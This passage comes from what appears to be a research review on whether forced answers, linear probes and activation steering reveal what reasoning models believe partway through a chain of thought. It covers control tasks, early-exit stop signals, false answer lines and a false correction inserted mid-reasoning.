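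Hewitt and Liang studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random label for every word in the vocabulary, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Knowing grammar doesn't help here. The probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. They then calculated

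selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The neural network's accuracy was weaker evidence about ELMo, because the network could learn almost any labelling of the words.

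The control works only because the random labels repeat. "Dog" has the same label in training and testing, so memorising that label helps in testing. Boppana and colleagues' random labels had no such pattern to learn.

Cox and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang but run no control task. This matters less than it would for a neural network, because their probe only subtracts two averages and has little capacity to memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such controls. Its probes predict whether an activation from a chain of thought will recover the answer when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. The real probes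 beat the controls by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B.

Low selectivity doesn't always mean a probe is at fault. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduces a probe that reached 74.5 percent on random labels, making it the least selective in the comparison by that measure, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone.

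High selectivity wouldn't settle whether the model believes the answer either, because the probe may be detecting something short of a conclusion. When Cox and colleagues used the logit lens to translate their directions into words, they got "impossible" for anachronisms and "unacceptable" for social questions, along with a lot of gibberish. They conclude that the probes find general concepts from which the answer follows, rather than a stored statement such as "my answer is A". Similarly, a person can find a sentence odd before deciding whether it is true.

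### Pushing the activations toward the other answer

Decoding can show that a pattern in the model's activations predicts its answer, but not that the pattern helps cause it. Steering is stronger evidence because it changes the pattern and checks whether the answer changes too. This comes closer to Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that the model use the representation.

Cox and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and added a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at every token after the prompt, in the layer where the probe worked best:

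x̃ₜ = xₜ + αw.

A positive α pushes toward yes and a negative one toward no. They report that steering flipped the answer in more than half of cases. This figure means little on its own, since a model disrupted enough to guess would also flip about half of its yes-or-no answers. As a control, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. The share of answers these pushes changed levelled off at around 50 percent, and the probe's direction was more effective for every model and task. The difference was largest in the 7- and 9-billion-parameter models, where random pushes changed the fewest answers. However, strong pushes often left no readable answer, and the flip rates exclude those cases.

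GPT-5-mini classified a random sample of 200 reasoning traces that led to flipped answers. It found that 47 supported the new answer with false premises, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. For example, a model defended "telling on people" by equating it with whistleblowing. Another 40 had true premises but a conclusion that didn't follow from them. In one of these, a model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement saying so implausible. More than half, 108, had both faults, and GPT-5-mini classed the remaining five as sound. On a second run, it gave the same verdict 81.5 percent of the time.

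Traces with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the flips probably came from damage to the model's reasoning. The confabulations are better evidence of a specific effect, because a model has to reason fairly well to choose a false premise that fits its conclusion.

### An opinion, or a push on the output?

Cox and colleagues kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the flips may have come from making "yes" or "no" more likely at that point, without changing what the model had concluded earlier. The steering can't have worked only by favouring a letter, because the options were shuffled. But true premises followed by the wrong conclusion are what we would expect if steering affected only the last few words. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer.

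The confabulations show that steering also affected the reasoning. But the model may not have had an earlier opinion for steering to change. Steering toward "acceptable" could make an action seem more acceptable to a model that had not yet reached a verdict, and the model would then argue accordingly.

Strong steering also shows only that the direction can change the model's answer, not that it normally does. As in the coat example, a more informative test would be to remove the direction, here only at the colon, and see whether the final answers change. If they don't, the model may be able to work out the answer again from the question.

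### Tool calls in reasoning models

When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering hardly did better than random pushes on any task. Activation edits had also barely affected this model's moves in the grid world. The researchers suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write and less on an early leaning. But their steering method may also suit GPT-OSS poorly, because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its internal networks. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, left GPT-OSS out of their steering tests for this reason.

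They steered two other reasoning models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which had to decide whether to call a software tool. A linear probe predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.9 before the first reasoning token. Its performance fell soon after the reasoning began and recovered by the end. The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time. They then pushed toward or away from a tool call, again using a difference between averages. With the strongest push, the decision changed in the following share of cases:

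| Model and test | From calling a tool to not calling one | From not calling a tool to calling one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, which changed no decisions. Qwen3-4B was easier to steer when it reasoned. With reasoning switched off, the strongest steering changed only 18 to 29 percent of its decisions. This is some evidence that steering acts through the reasoning and not only on the final output, but the difference could also arise because a model that reasons writes more tokens, and steering is applied to each one.

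In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could only set the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it still noted that the request was about playing music, not the volume, but concluded that it should set the volume to 100. The steering direction may represent a decision to call a tool, but it could also represent the judgement that a suitable tool is available, which would then lead to that decision.

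### Sums that need the working

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, first posted in December 2024) has the opposite conclusion in its title. A typical problem was "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the model how to write out the solution, first finding that B is 5 and then that A is 6. The researchers trained linear probes to read the value of each variable at every token and layer. They didn't use a control task for this, but they kept the equations in the training and test problems separate so that the probes couldn't memorise sums.

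Before the reasoning began, the best probes on Qwen2.5-7B correctly read B, which takes one addition to compute, 50.5 percent of the time, and A, which takes two, 17.9 percent of the time. During the reasoning, the best probes read both correctly at least 97 percent of the time. In all nine models tested, probes could not read either value reliably until the model had started writing out its solution.

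Kudo and colleagues then replaced some of the activations with ones from a different problem, and counted how often the model gave that problem's answer. It often did so when they replaced activations over the reasoning, especially near the end, but replacing those over the question had a limited effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, each step depended mainly on the equations that had most recently stated the numbers it needed.

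This is weaker evidence against an early answer than it seems, because the researchers kept the written reasoning fixed. Editing the question's activations couldn't change that text, which already contained the numbers needed for the answer. A model that had worked out 6 in advance but copied its final answer from the reasoning would have given the same result. In Cox and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the steered model could write different reasoning. Kudo and colleagues say they did not investigate how the question's activations shape the reasoning, so the two sets of interventions don't contradict each other.

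The probe results differ, probably mostly because the tasks do. A model can recognise an iPhone at Iwo Jima as an anachronism by recalling when iPhones appeared, but to find A it has to add twice in the right order. Kudo and colleagues point out that Cox's probes also did poorly on logical deduction, the task most like their own.

How much the reasoning helps doesn't fully explain how well the probes predict the final answers, though. Reasoning improved the models' accuracy by about the same amount on sport as on logical deduction, but the probes were much better on sport, with an average AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.75. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, 24 points, but also had the most accurate probe. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least accurate probe. That model's final answers were right only 62 percent of the time, and if many of them were close to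 guesses, no probe could have predicted them well.

The arithmetic result is now mainly of historical interest. It describes 2024 models that followed a short, fixed format. Newer models can do more without writing anything down, as Olmo-3-7B did with its additions. The result still illustrates that a model can reliably reach an answer that a simple probe can't read beforehand.

### Strong first answers and the reasoning that follows

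Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, treat the answer a model would give without reasoning as its belief. For each question, they record the probability pᵢ that the model gives each of the n options when it answers directly. They measure the strength of the belief by the entropy

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pₙ ln pₙ) / ln n,

which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. With probabilities of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent, H is about 0.12, which indicates a strong belief.

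Wan and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and looked most closely at Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. When Mistral's belief was strong, it tended to write shorter reasoning, concentrating on one answer and explaining less about why the others were wrong. The reasoning also supported its first answer more often. They call this confirmation bias, after people's tendency to seek out and interpret evidence in favour of what they already believe.

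Next, the researchers gave one model another model's reasoning for an answer that differed from the first model's own. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral adopted the answer supported by OLMo2's reasoning in 51 percent of cases when its own belief was strong and 83 percent when it was weak. OLMo2 adopted the answer supported by Mistral's reasoning in 50 and 78 percent of cases, respectively.

The direct-answer probabilities predict how a model will reason and how readily it will change its answer. But they come from a forced answer, taken before the first reasoning step, so the same doubts apply to them. The evidence is also correlational, so an easy question may produce both a confident direct answer and a short, one-sided explanation without the answer causing the explanation. A model that resists another model's reasoning may not be biased. Wan and colleagues selected reasoning that was sufficient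 to support an answer but not necessarily correct, and a model that is confident and right should resist it.

### Confidence and backtracking

Researchers can also test whether a state they find by questioning a model affects what it does when nobody questions it. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) did this with three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They looked at points where the model proposed an answer and then either stopped or backtracked, for instance by writing "Wait". The models proposed answers about eight times per trace on average, but about 87 percent of the traces contained only one distinct answer.

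After a proposal, the researchers added a sentence that the model had to complete with its confidence from 0 to 9. They averaged the activations at the end of this sentence separately for high and low ratings, and used the difference between the two averages as a confidence direction. They then applied this direction to ordinary traces, without the added sentence. Pushing toward high confidence at a proposal made the next word 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to begin a backtrack, depending on the model, and pushing toward low confidence made it 36 to 42 points more likely.

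They compared this with a commitment direction, which they obtained directly from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. It controlled backtracking about as well, but had much less effect on stated confidence:

| Model | Change in stated confidence, confidence direction | Change in stated confidence, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 4.3 | 1.2 |
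| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The figures are the differences in rating between a push up and a push down. The confidence and commitment directions were almost at right angles, so they are distinct. The commitment direction may mostly affect the choice of the next word. In Olmo, the logit lens linked the commitment direction to the end-of-thinking token and to words such as "However", and the confidence direction to "flawless" and "questionable".

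Cheng and colleagues kept steering the model after it proposed an answer mid-trace. Steering toward confidence shortened the rest of the trace by an average of 1,323 tokens, and steering away from confidence lengthened it by 2,511, with little loss of accuracy. This is better evidence than a stated percentage alone that asking a model about its confidence can reveal something connected to its behaviour. But it concerns confidence in an answer the model has already written, not whether an unfinished trace contains an answer at all.

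Without steering, the activations' position along the confidence direction also correlated more strongly than the stated rating with whether the model stopped, in two of the models. The rank correlations were 0.64 for the activations and 0.26 for the rating in Qwen3, and 0.49 and 0.33 in Olmo. In the distilled model, the position along the direction did not correlate with stopping, although steering worked there too.

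Cheng and colleagues therefore caution that steering may use the direction more strongly than a model normally does. They also found traces in which a model stopped without being confident, writing that it had spent long enough on the problem and would go with the answer it had.

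## What the stop signal and the wording of the prompt do to the answer

A forced answer depends on a signal that the reasoning is over, usually an inserted end-of-thinking token. If the model carries on reasoning anyway, its first few tokens after the signal may not be an answer it has settled on. Most forced-answer experiments can't detect this continued reasoning, because they accept only a letter or a few words. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the token and let the model respond at any length.

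### Reasoning after the end-of-thinking token

The early-exit methods DEER and DynaSoR save computation by forcing trial answers during the reasoning and ending it once the model seems to have its answer. When the model writes "Wait", DEER adds the words "Final Answer" and the opening of a box, lets the model fill in the box, and averages the probabilities of the tokens written there. If the average exceeds 95 percent, DEER ends the reasoning. DynaSoR forces an answer every 256 tokens and ends the reasoning when three answers in a row agree. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar rule at sentence boundaries.

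Once either method had chosen a stopping point, Koh and colleagues inserted the end-of-thinking token there. The model should then have written up its solution and stopped. In many cases it wrote at length and then produced a second end-of-thinking token of its own. The regeneration rate is the percentage of questions on which this happened. The table gives averages over four mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond:

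| Model | Regeneration rate with DEER | Regeneration rate with DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The rates for two models of the same size differ about tenfold, so training probably matters as well as size. Traces that the model ended by itself before either method took effect also lower the averages, because a second token never appeared in them for any model or test. Among the traces that DEER cut short, QwQ-32B's rate was 45.6 percent.

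The rate also depends on how much of the reasoning DEER removes. For the 14-billion-parameter distilled model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the rate was low when DEER removed less than a fifth of the trace and about 40 percent when it removed at least nine tenths.

The text before the second token looks like the reasoning that the cut had removed. On problems from the AIME competition, the same model wrote a median of 4,674 tokens and 22 "Waits" before it produced the second token, then 463 tokens and no "Waits" after it. Over 168 such cases from all five tests, the length of the text before the second token correlated with the number of reasoning tokens saved by the cut (0.67), and the length of the text after it correlated with the length of the model's normal reply (0.71). Koh and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, since they can't observe whether the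 model is still reasoning internally.

Models also resumed reasoning more often when the trial answer was wrong. On MATH-500, DEER stopped QwQ-32B on 443 questions because the trial answer had passed the 95 percent threshold. The trial answer was wrong on 111 of them, and the model went on to write a second token on 76.6 percent of those. The totals imply a rate of about 35 percent when the trial answer was right. Some trial answers may have counted as wrong only because of the 30-token limit. An experimenter who recorded only the trial answers would have counted all 443 as firm beliefs, although the model kept reasoning after nearly half of them.

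### Turning up attention to the stop signal

One possible explanation is that the model gives the inserted token too little weight. When a language model computes its next token, components called attention heads each divide a total weight of one among the earlier tokens. The weight determines how much information the head takes from each. Koh and colleagues added a constant α to the score from which each head calculates the inserted token's weight. If the weight was w, it becomes

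w′ = w·e^α / (w·e^α + 1 − w).

With α = 4, a weight of 1 percent rises to about 36 percent. They used this value for the 14-billion-parameter distilled model and α = 2 for QwQ-32B:

| Model and method | Regeneration rate | Accuracy | Tokens in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 14B, DEER | 16.3% → 3.8% | 73.3% → 75.1% | 1,252 → 667 |
| R1-Distill 14B, DynaSoR | 28.4% → 13.0% | 74.0% → 70.0% | 1,761 → 1,065 |
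| QwQ-32B, DEER | 33.9% → 28.0% | 83.2% → 81.1% | 2,282 → 2,213 |
| QwQ-32B, DynaSoR | 22.8% → 14.8% | 84.2% → 80.3% | 2,055 → 1,615 |

In the distilled model, the effect was specific to the stop signal. Adding the same constant for the token that opens the reasoning, or for a token ten places before the stop signal, did not clearly reduce regeneration. Adding it for the token immediately before the stop signal made regeneration more common.

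Weak attention explains less of QwQ-32B's behaviour. When Koh and colleagues gave that model an empty reasoning section, it wrote another end-of-thinking token 60.3 percent of the time, while the other models rarely or never did. The researchers attribute this to a pattern QwQ-32B learned in training.

Average accuracy changed little, but accuracy on some groups of questions changed more. With DEER, the distilled model had resumed reasoning on 99 of the MATH-500 questions. Increasing its attention to the stop signal lowered its accuracy on these from 91.9 to 79.8 percent. On 44 such questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 84.1 to 68.2 percent. On the remaining questions, it rose slightly, from 86.3 to 89.5 percent on MATH-500 and from 91.5 to 93.7 percent on GSM8K. The resumed reasoning was evidently still contributing to the answers, at least on some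 questions where DEER had classified the reasoning as complete.

### What a one-token answer can hide

Koh and colleagues also tried changing the text around the stop signal. Opening a box for the answer immediately after the end-of-thinking token reduced the distilled model's regeneration rate from 16.3 to 1.6 percent and its average reply from 1,252 to 136 tokens. Announcing the answer in a phrase before the token reduced the rate to 0.1 percent. The researchers then removed the phrase and prevented the model from writing a second end-of-thinking token. This made the regeneration rate zero by design, but the replies grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell to 69.4 percent. The lack of a second token is therefore not evidence that the reasoning has ended.

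The answer openings in forced-answer experiments work much like the box, since they leave the model little room to write anything except an option. Suppose two models both answer B. One would write nothing more, but the other, if allowed to continue, would write "B? Wait, I haven't checked the second condition", reason for another page and end with D. A one-token readout records the same answer for both. Boppana and colleagues chose the prompts that most reliably drew an immediate letter, which makes such cases harder to notice.

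The box did not reduce average accuracy, which was 74.2 percent with it and 73.3 percent without. This is somewhat reassuring, but DEER had already selected points where the model gave a trial answer with high confidence. An experimenter who forces an answer after every sentence also does so where the model has no confident answer.

The problem may also be small in some models. Qwen3-14B rarely resumed reasoning. Datta and colleagues' results come mostly from Qwen3 models, so the problem may affect them less than it would affect results from QwQ-32B. Koh and colleagues did not test the full DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS.

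### A few words more or less

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) describes a common stop signal: the end-of-thinking token followed by "Final Answer:". Whether the added words matter depends on the model. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens after the end-of-thinking token. A low value should mean that the model has settled on an answer. On MATH-500, the paper compared this measure with the point in the trace at which accuracy stopped improving. For two older distilled R1 models, which read traces written by another model, the measure matched that point only if the prompt also included "The final answer:". Two newer models did not need those words. When the words are left out, the next token may begin an explanation, so the measure may reflect uncertainty about phrasing instead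 of the answer.

Even a sentence that looks harmless can distort the answers. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave models worked solutions to GSM8K problems and asked for the answer. In some versions, Garcia replaced the line stating the answer but left the calculation unchanged. With "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." as the replacement, Qwen2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 out of 100 answers. With "The calculation above gives the result." instead, accuracy rose from 6 to 27 percent, still far below the 61 percent with the original line.

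### Following the last line

Garcia focused mainly on the line that states the answer. Researchers often corrupt parts of a chain of thought to find out which steps the answer depends on. If the text ends with "The answer is 24", corrupting the last part also changes that line, and the model may simply copy the new number.

Garcia changed numbers and operations in the last third of each solution, and Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 97 to 21 percent. When Garcia first removed the answer line, the same kind of corruption lowered accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent. Most of the original drop therefore came from the stated answer rather than the steps before it. Other corruption experiments may have the same problem if their text ends by stating its answer.

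Garcia also ran the test in the other direction, adding an answer line to reasoning that had none. This used 60 artificial problems and a model that the paper doesn't name at that point, though the scores are close to those of Qwen2.5-3B:

| Text given to the model | Correct answers | Answers matching the false line |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 8.3% | n/a |
| Question and reasoning | 16.7% | n/a |
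| The same, with a correct answer line added | 56.7% | n/a |
| The same, with a false answer line added | 0% | 61.7% |

The model followed the false line on 37 problems, but it had solved only ten with the reasoning alone, so this doesn't show that it abandoned 37 conclusions of its own. It followed the false line about as often as it gave the right answer when the line was correct, as one might expect if it had little else to base its answer on.

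Other tests used models that could solve the problem from the reasoning. Garcia took correct GSM8K solutions and changed only the last line, so that it stated a false answer. Qwen2.5-3B followed the false line on 63 percent of 500 problems. Qwen2.5-7B got 99 percent right when there was no answer line and none right when there was a false one. It gave the false answer on all 200 problems if stray minus signs are ignored, but on 30 percent if answers with a stray sign count as different. When Qwen2.5-3B was given solutions it had written itself, it followed a false last line on 69 percent of the problems it had originally got right.

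The position of the false answer strongly affects how often a model follows it. In a test on 100 problems, Qwen2.5-7B followed the false answer 59 percent of the time when it was the last step and 2 percent of the time when it was in a header before the question. In another experiment, with 500 examples for each position, the rates were 5 percent near the beginning of the solution, 1 percent in the middle and 39 percent at the end. A neutral sentence in the last position never produced the false answer, so position alone did not cause the effect.

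Larger models mostly resisted, with rates of 48 percent for Qwen3-14B, 30 percent for Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, 6 percent for Qwen2.5-14B and 1 percent for Qwen2.5-32B. The exact ranking means little, because these tests varied in wording and sample size, and Qwen2.5-14B's rate was 17.5 percent in a different version. But we can't assume that a finding from a 3-billion-parameter model holds for R1 or GPT-OSS.

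Garcia also made Qwen2.5-3B answer before the first step and after each step of its solutions to 200 problems. Accuracy was 1.5 percent before the first step, 2 percent after it, 14 percent after the second and 27 percent after the third, compared with 56 percent for complete solutions. Garcia concludes that the model doesn't settle on its answer early. But the other experiments suggest that this model's answers largely follow whatever result appears in the text, so low accuracy early on could mean only that no result has appeared yet.

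### Removing the answer statement

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Work at Probe Time?*, seem to reach a different conclusion. They had one model write its reasoning, then inserted that reasoning into a conversation as an earlier reply. The same model or another one then had to answer with only a letter. Like Boppana and colleagues, they converted the scores of the permitted letters into probabilities. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, LogiQA and MedQA (a set of medical exam questions), with 1,500 examples for each condition.

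Wang and Wei used a program to remove sentences that declared the answer, such as those containing "the answer is". These sentences made up roughly 3 to 11 percent of the reasoning, and removing them caused little or no loss of accuracy. Removing more and more text from the end lowered accuracy gradually, with no sharp drop when the final sentence was removed. Deleting the correct value everywhere in the reasoning lowered accuracy moderately. Replacing it everywhere with the value of a wrong option lowered accuracy more, but the models still seldom chose that option.

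The two papers manipulated different things. Wang and Wei removed true answer statements, whereas Garcia's most striking results come from adding false ones. A model can follow a closing line when there is one and manage without it when there isn't. Qwen2.5-3B did both in Garcia's experiments: removing the line lowered its accuracy from 97 to 96 percent, yet it usually followed a false line. (With three other replacement sentences, removing the line lowered accuracy from 95 percent to between 61 and 75, so that result also depends on the wording.)

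Removing the sentence that declares the answer also leaves much of the answer in place. In one of Wang and Wei's examples, the task is to find the probability that two events both occur. Without the declaration, the reasoning still ends with an equation whose result is 0.4, so the model only has to find the matching option.

Wang and Wei swapped values inside the reasoning, where Garcia found that models rarely follow a false answer. The models differ too, but the papers hardly disagree on Qwen2.5-14B, which produced the answers in two of Wang and Wei's four set-ups and followed Garcia's false closing line only 6 percent of the time.

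The tasks probably also contribute to the difference. In one of those set-ups, Qwen2.5-14B answered 50.9 percent of the ten-option MMLU-Pro questions correctly without reasoning, which suggests it often knew enough to reject a false value. The model in Garcia's insertion test seldom had such knowledge, since it solved only 8.3 percent of the problems from the question alone. Wang and Wei didn't add a false closing line to the reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the models, the tasks or the position of the false answer.

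They also found that the reasoning could still help after they had destroyed its logic. With the same set-up and questions, they shuffled the text in several ways:

| Reasoning given to Qwen2.5-14B | Accuracy on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|
| None | 50.9% |
| All words shuffled | 66.5% |
| Pairs of neighbouring words kept together, pairs shuffled | 76.5% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.1% |
| Original order | 83.9% |

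Passages from Wikipedia on the same topic gave almost no benefit, so the words have to come from reasoning about the question, but they don't have to form an argument. This makes answer trajectories harder to interpret. A forced answer may become more accurate along a trace because relevant words and numbers accumulate, even if the model isn't following the argument. The effect may be weaker in the first half of a trace, though, because the shuffled texts came from complete reasoning and usually contained the result somewhere.

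Unfinished traces often contain answer statements too, because models tend to propose an answer several times before they stop. If an experimenter cuts the trace just after "so it should be C" and forces an answer, the model may repeat the C it has just written. It may well accept that answer, since it wrote the sentence itself, but a reader then learns nothing from the forced answer that wasn't already in the text.

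### Controls for a forced-answer study

A study should stop each trace with several wordings: the bare end-of-thinking token, the token followed by "Final answer:", and a phrase about limited time, each with more than one answer opening. It should report the share of prefixes at which all these combinations produce the same answer, because averages can agree even when the wordings give different answers on many individual questions. It should also test the wordings on completed traces, where the right output is known, which would have exposed Garcia's minus signs.

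The model also needs a way to abstain, for example a fifth option that says "not yet determined". Some models may never choose this option and others may choose it too readily, so it should be tested in two cases. A model should seldom choose it after a completed trace, and should often choose it before the first step of a calculation that it can't do without writing. A less intrusive measure is the probability the model gives the end-of-thinking token at the cut, before anyone inserts it. According to *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, the token is often among the ten most likely after a sentence, while the model is still more likely to continue with words such as "wait" or "but". *When Is Thinking Enough?* instead asks the model whether its reasoning so far is sufficient, but the response is itself an elicited answer.

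Researchers should let the model reply at any length on a separate branch, then check whether it resumes reasoning and whether it ends with the answer it gave when allowed only one token. They can use this check to identify prefixes where the short answer is suspect. If an answer trajectory looks much the same without those prefixes, the model's failure to stop reasoning is unlikely to explain it. The free reply can't replace the short one, because a model that reasons for another 2,000 tokens is no longer answering from the original prefix.

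Finally, researchers should remove sentences that state a candidate answer from the prefix and force the answer again. As Wang and Wei's example shows, they also have to remove results that appear only in equations. Because a deletion can disrupt the text in other ways, they should compare the result with the answer forced from a prefix missing an equally long sentence that contains no candidate. If the forced answer changes only when the candidate is missing, the model probably copied it. If the answer stays the same, the model can produce it from the question and the remaining text.

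## A false correction inserted mid-reasoning: the answer now against the answer later

Garcia's models had to answer directly after a false closing line, with no chance to check it. Zhou and colleagues put a similar false statement in the middle of a trace. They forced an answer right after it and, on separate branches, let the model finish its reasoning. The forced answer usually repeated the false statement, but the final answer was nearly always correct.

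### Two probabilities at the same prefix

For a prefix that ends at step t, let πₜ be the probability that the forced answer is correct, and Φₜ the probability that the eventual answer will be correct. Zhou and colleagues call πₜ commitment and Φₜ verdict. The name "commitment" can mislead because πₜ measures correctness, not conviction, so a model that firmly holds a wrong answer has a commitment of zero.

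Let Y be 1 if the eventual answer turns out correct and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Φₜ = E[Y | text up to step t],

where E stands for the average over all the ways the model might continue from that text. Suppose Φₜ is 50 percent. The next paragraph will contain either a useful idea, after which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time, or a false start, after which it succeeds 20 percent of the time. The two must then be equally likely. If the useful idea came two times in three, the model would succeed in 2/3 × 80 + 1/3 × 20 = 60 percent of runs, and the forecast should have been 60 percent to begin with. In general,

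E[Φₜ₊₁ | text up to step t] = Φₜ.

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. It may jump a lot, but its expected change, given the text so far, is zero. This holds whether further reasoning helps or harms the model, because an exact forecast already includes the effect of that reasoning.

Nothing similar constrains the forced answer. In the coat example, the probability of "144" was low until the model subtracted 36 from 180. Anyone who knew how the model solves such problems could have predicted the rise. Zhou and colleagues call the expected change at each step the drift:

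bₜ = E[πₜ₊₁ − πₜ | text up to step t].

Drift is positive when further reasoning is likely to improve the model's current answer and negative when it is likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

At the end of the trace, the current answer is the eventual answer, so π finishes at Y. The expected changes along the way must therefore add up to the distance between πₜ and the expected value of Y, which is Φₜ:

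Φₜ − πₜ = E[bₜ + bₜ₊₁ + … until the trace ends | text up to step t].

The gap between the two probabilities equals the change in accuracy expected from further reasoning. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two traces that each have a 50 percent chance of ending with the correct answer. In one, the current answer is right 75 percent of the time, so continuing lowers expected accuracy by 25 points. In the other, the current answer is right 25 percent of the time, so continuing raises it by 25 points. A perfect forecast of the outcome is 50 percent in both cases. So a probe that forecasts the final answer, like Boppana and colleagues', can be perfectly accurate without revealing what the model would answer now.

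Exact forecasts that use all the text so far have the martingale property, but real probes may lack it. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate probe to estimate each probability, then a small network to predict how each probe's output would change next. On a scale where zero means no predictability, changes in the verdict probe's output scored 0.249 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, not far below the commitment probe's 0.284. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the verdict probe's changes were more predictable than the commitment probe's, at 0.244 compared with 0.221. The researchers could not establish why.

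Forgetting is one possible reason that a measured belief drifts predictably. If someone sees a hint that is right 80 percent of the time and then forgets it, her forecast goes from 80 percent back to 50. Anyone who knows she will forget can predict the fall, even though each forecast is right given what she remembers. A probe that reads the activations at a single position may lose earlier information in the same way, so the drift can come from the probe.

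### The inserted correction

The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small distilled model, on problems from MATH-500. Zhou and colleagues looked for the first correct forced answer within the first 2,048 tokens of each trace. They then drew 96 of these points at random.

At each point, the researchers added this to the prefix: "Wait, I made an error earlier. Rechecking carefully, the correct answer should be W." For W, they used the wrong answer the model had given most often on that problem in other runs. If it had given no wrong answers, they used the correct answer plus 1, provided the correct answer was a whole number. W was one of the model's own mistakes at 60 points and an invented one at 30. They dropped the other six points because neither method produced a W.

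They then forced an answer immediately after the insertion and drew four fresh continuations. As a control, they used a sentence that announced a mistake and a new attempt at the solution but named no answer:

| Inserted text | Forced answer correct | Continuations ending correct | Continuations ending correct without the insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error announced, wrong answer named (90 points) | 32.2% | 93.6% | 94.4% |
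| Error announced, no answer named (96 points) | 91.7% | 95.8% | 94.8% |

Before the insertion, every forced answer was correct, because the researchers had selected only points where it was. After the insertion, 64.4 percent of the forced answers were W. Yet only 5.0 percent of the continuations ended at W, and the insertion may not have caused some of those, since W was often a mistake the model was prone to anyway. Final accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a gain of 1.7 points to a loss of 3.6.

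A plot of the forced answers would have shown a change of mind at 61 of the 90 points, even though the false correction hardly changed the model's eventual answers. The forced answers at those 61 points were clearly poor reports of any lasting belief. If the model had come to believe W in a way that guided the rest of its reasoning, far more continuations should have ended in W.

### Copied, or believed for a moment

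The model may still have believed W briefly. If a colleague tells someone that she has made a mistake and the answer is 24, she might accept this, start to check it, and return to her own answer a minute later. Asked in between, she would have sincerely answered "24". Zhou and colleagues' results fit this explanation as well as they fit the explanation that the model merely copied the last number in the text.

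The control sentence announced an error without giving an alternative, and it changed few answers. This shows that naming W matters, but we would expect that whether or not the model was copying W. A person told only that she has made a mistake has no other answer to offer, and if pressed she would probably repeat the old one.

The recovery is ambiguous too. The correct answer may have remained in the model's activations while the forced answer was W. Or the model may have worked it out again, which would not be hard because the prefix still contained the reasoning that first led to it.

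Forcing further answers at short intervals after the insertion would help separate these possibilities. If the model was only copying, the correct answer should return as soon as a few neutral words separate W from the stop signal. A short-lived belief should last until the model finds something wrong with W. Researchers could also use a separate branch to ask a question that W and the correct answer would settle differently, such as whether the result is greater than 100. A model that replied in line with W would at least be using that number and not just repeating it.

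Another difficulty is that the model didn't write the inserted sentence. A correction the model makes itself usually follows from something in its reasoning and might last longer. But the unaltered traces suggest that many natural lapses are also temporary. In 40 of 367 traces, the forced answer went from correct to wrong at some point, but only 13 traces ended with a wrong answer after a correct forced answer earlier.

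### How long a correct answer lasts

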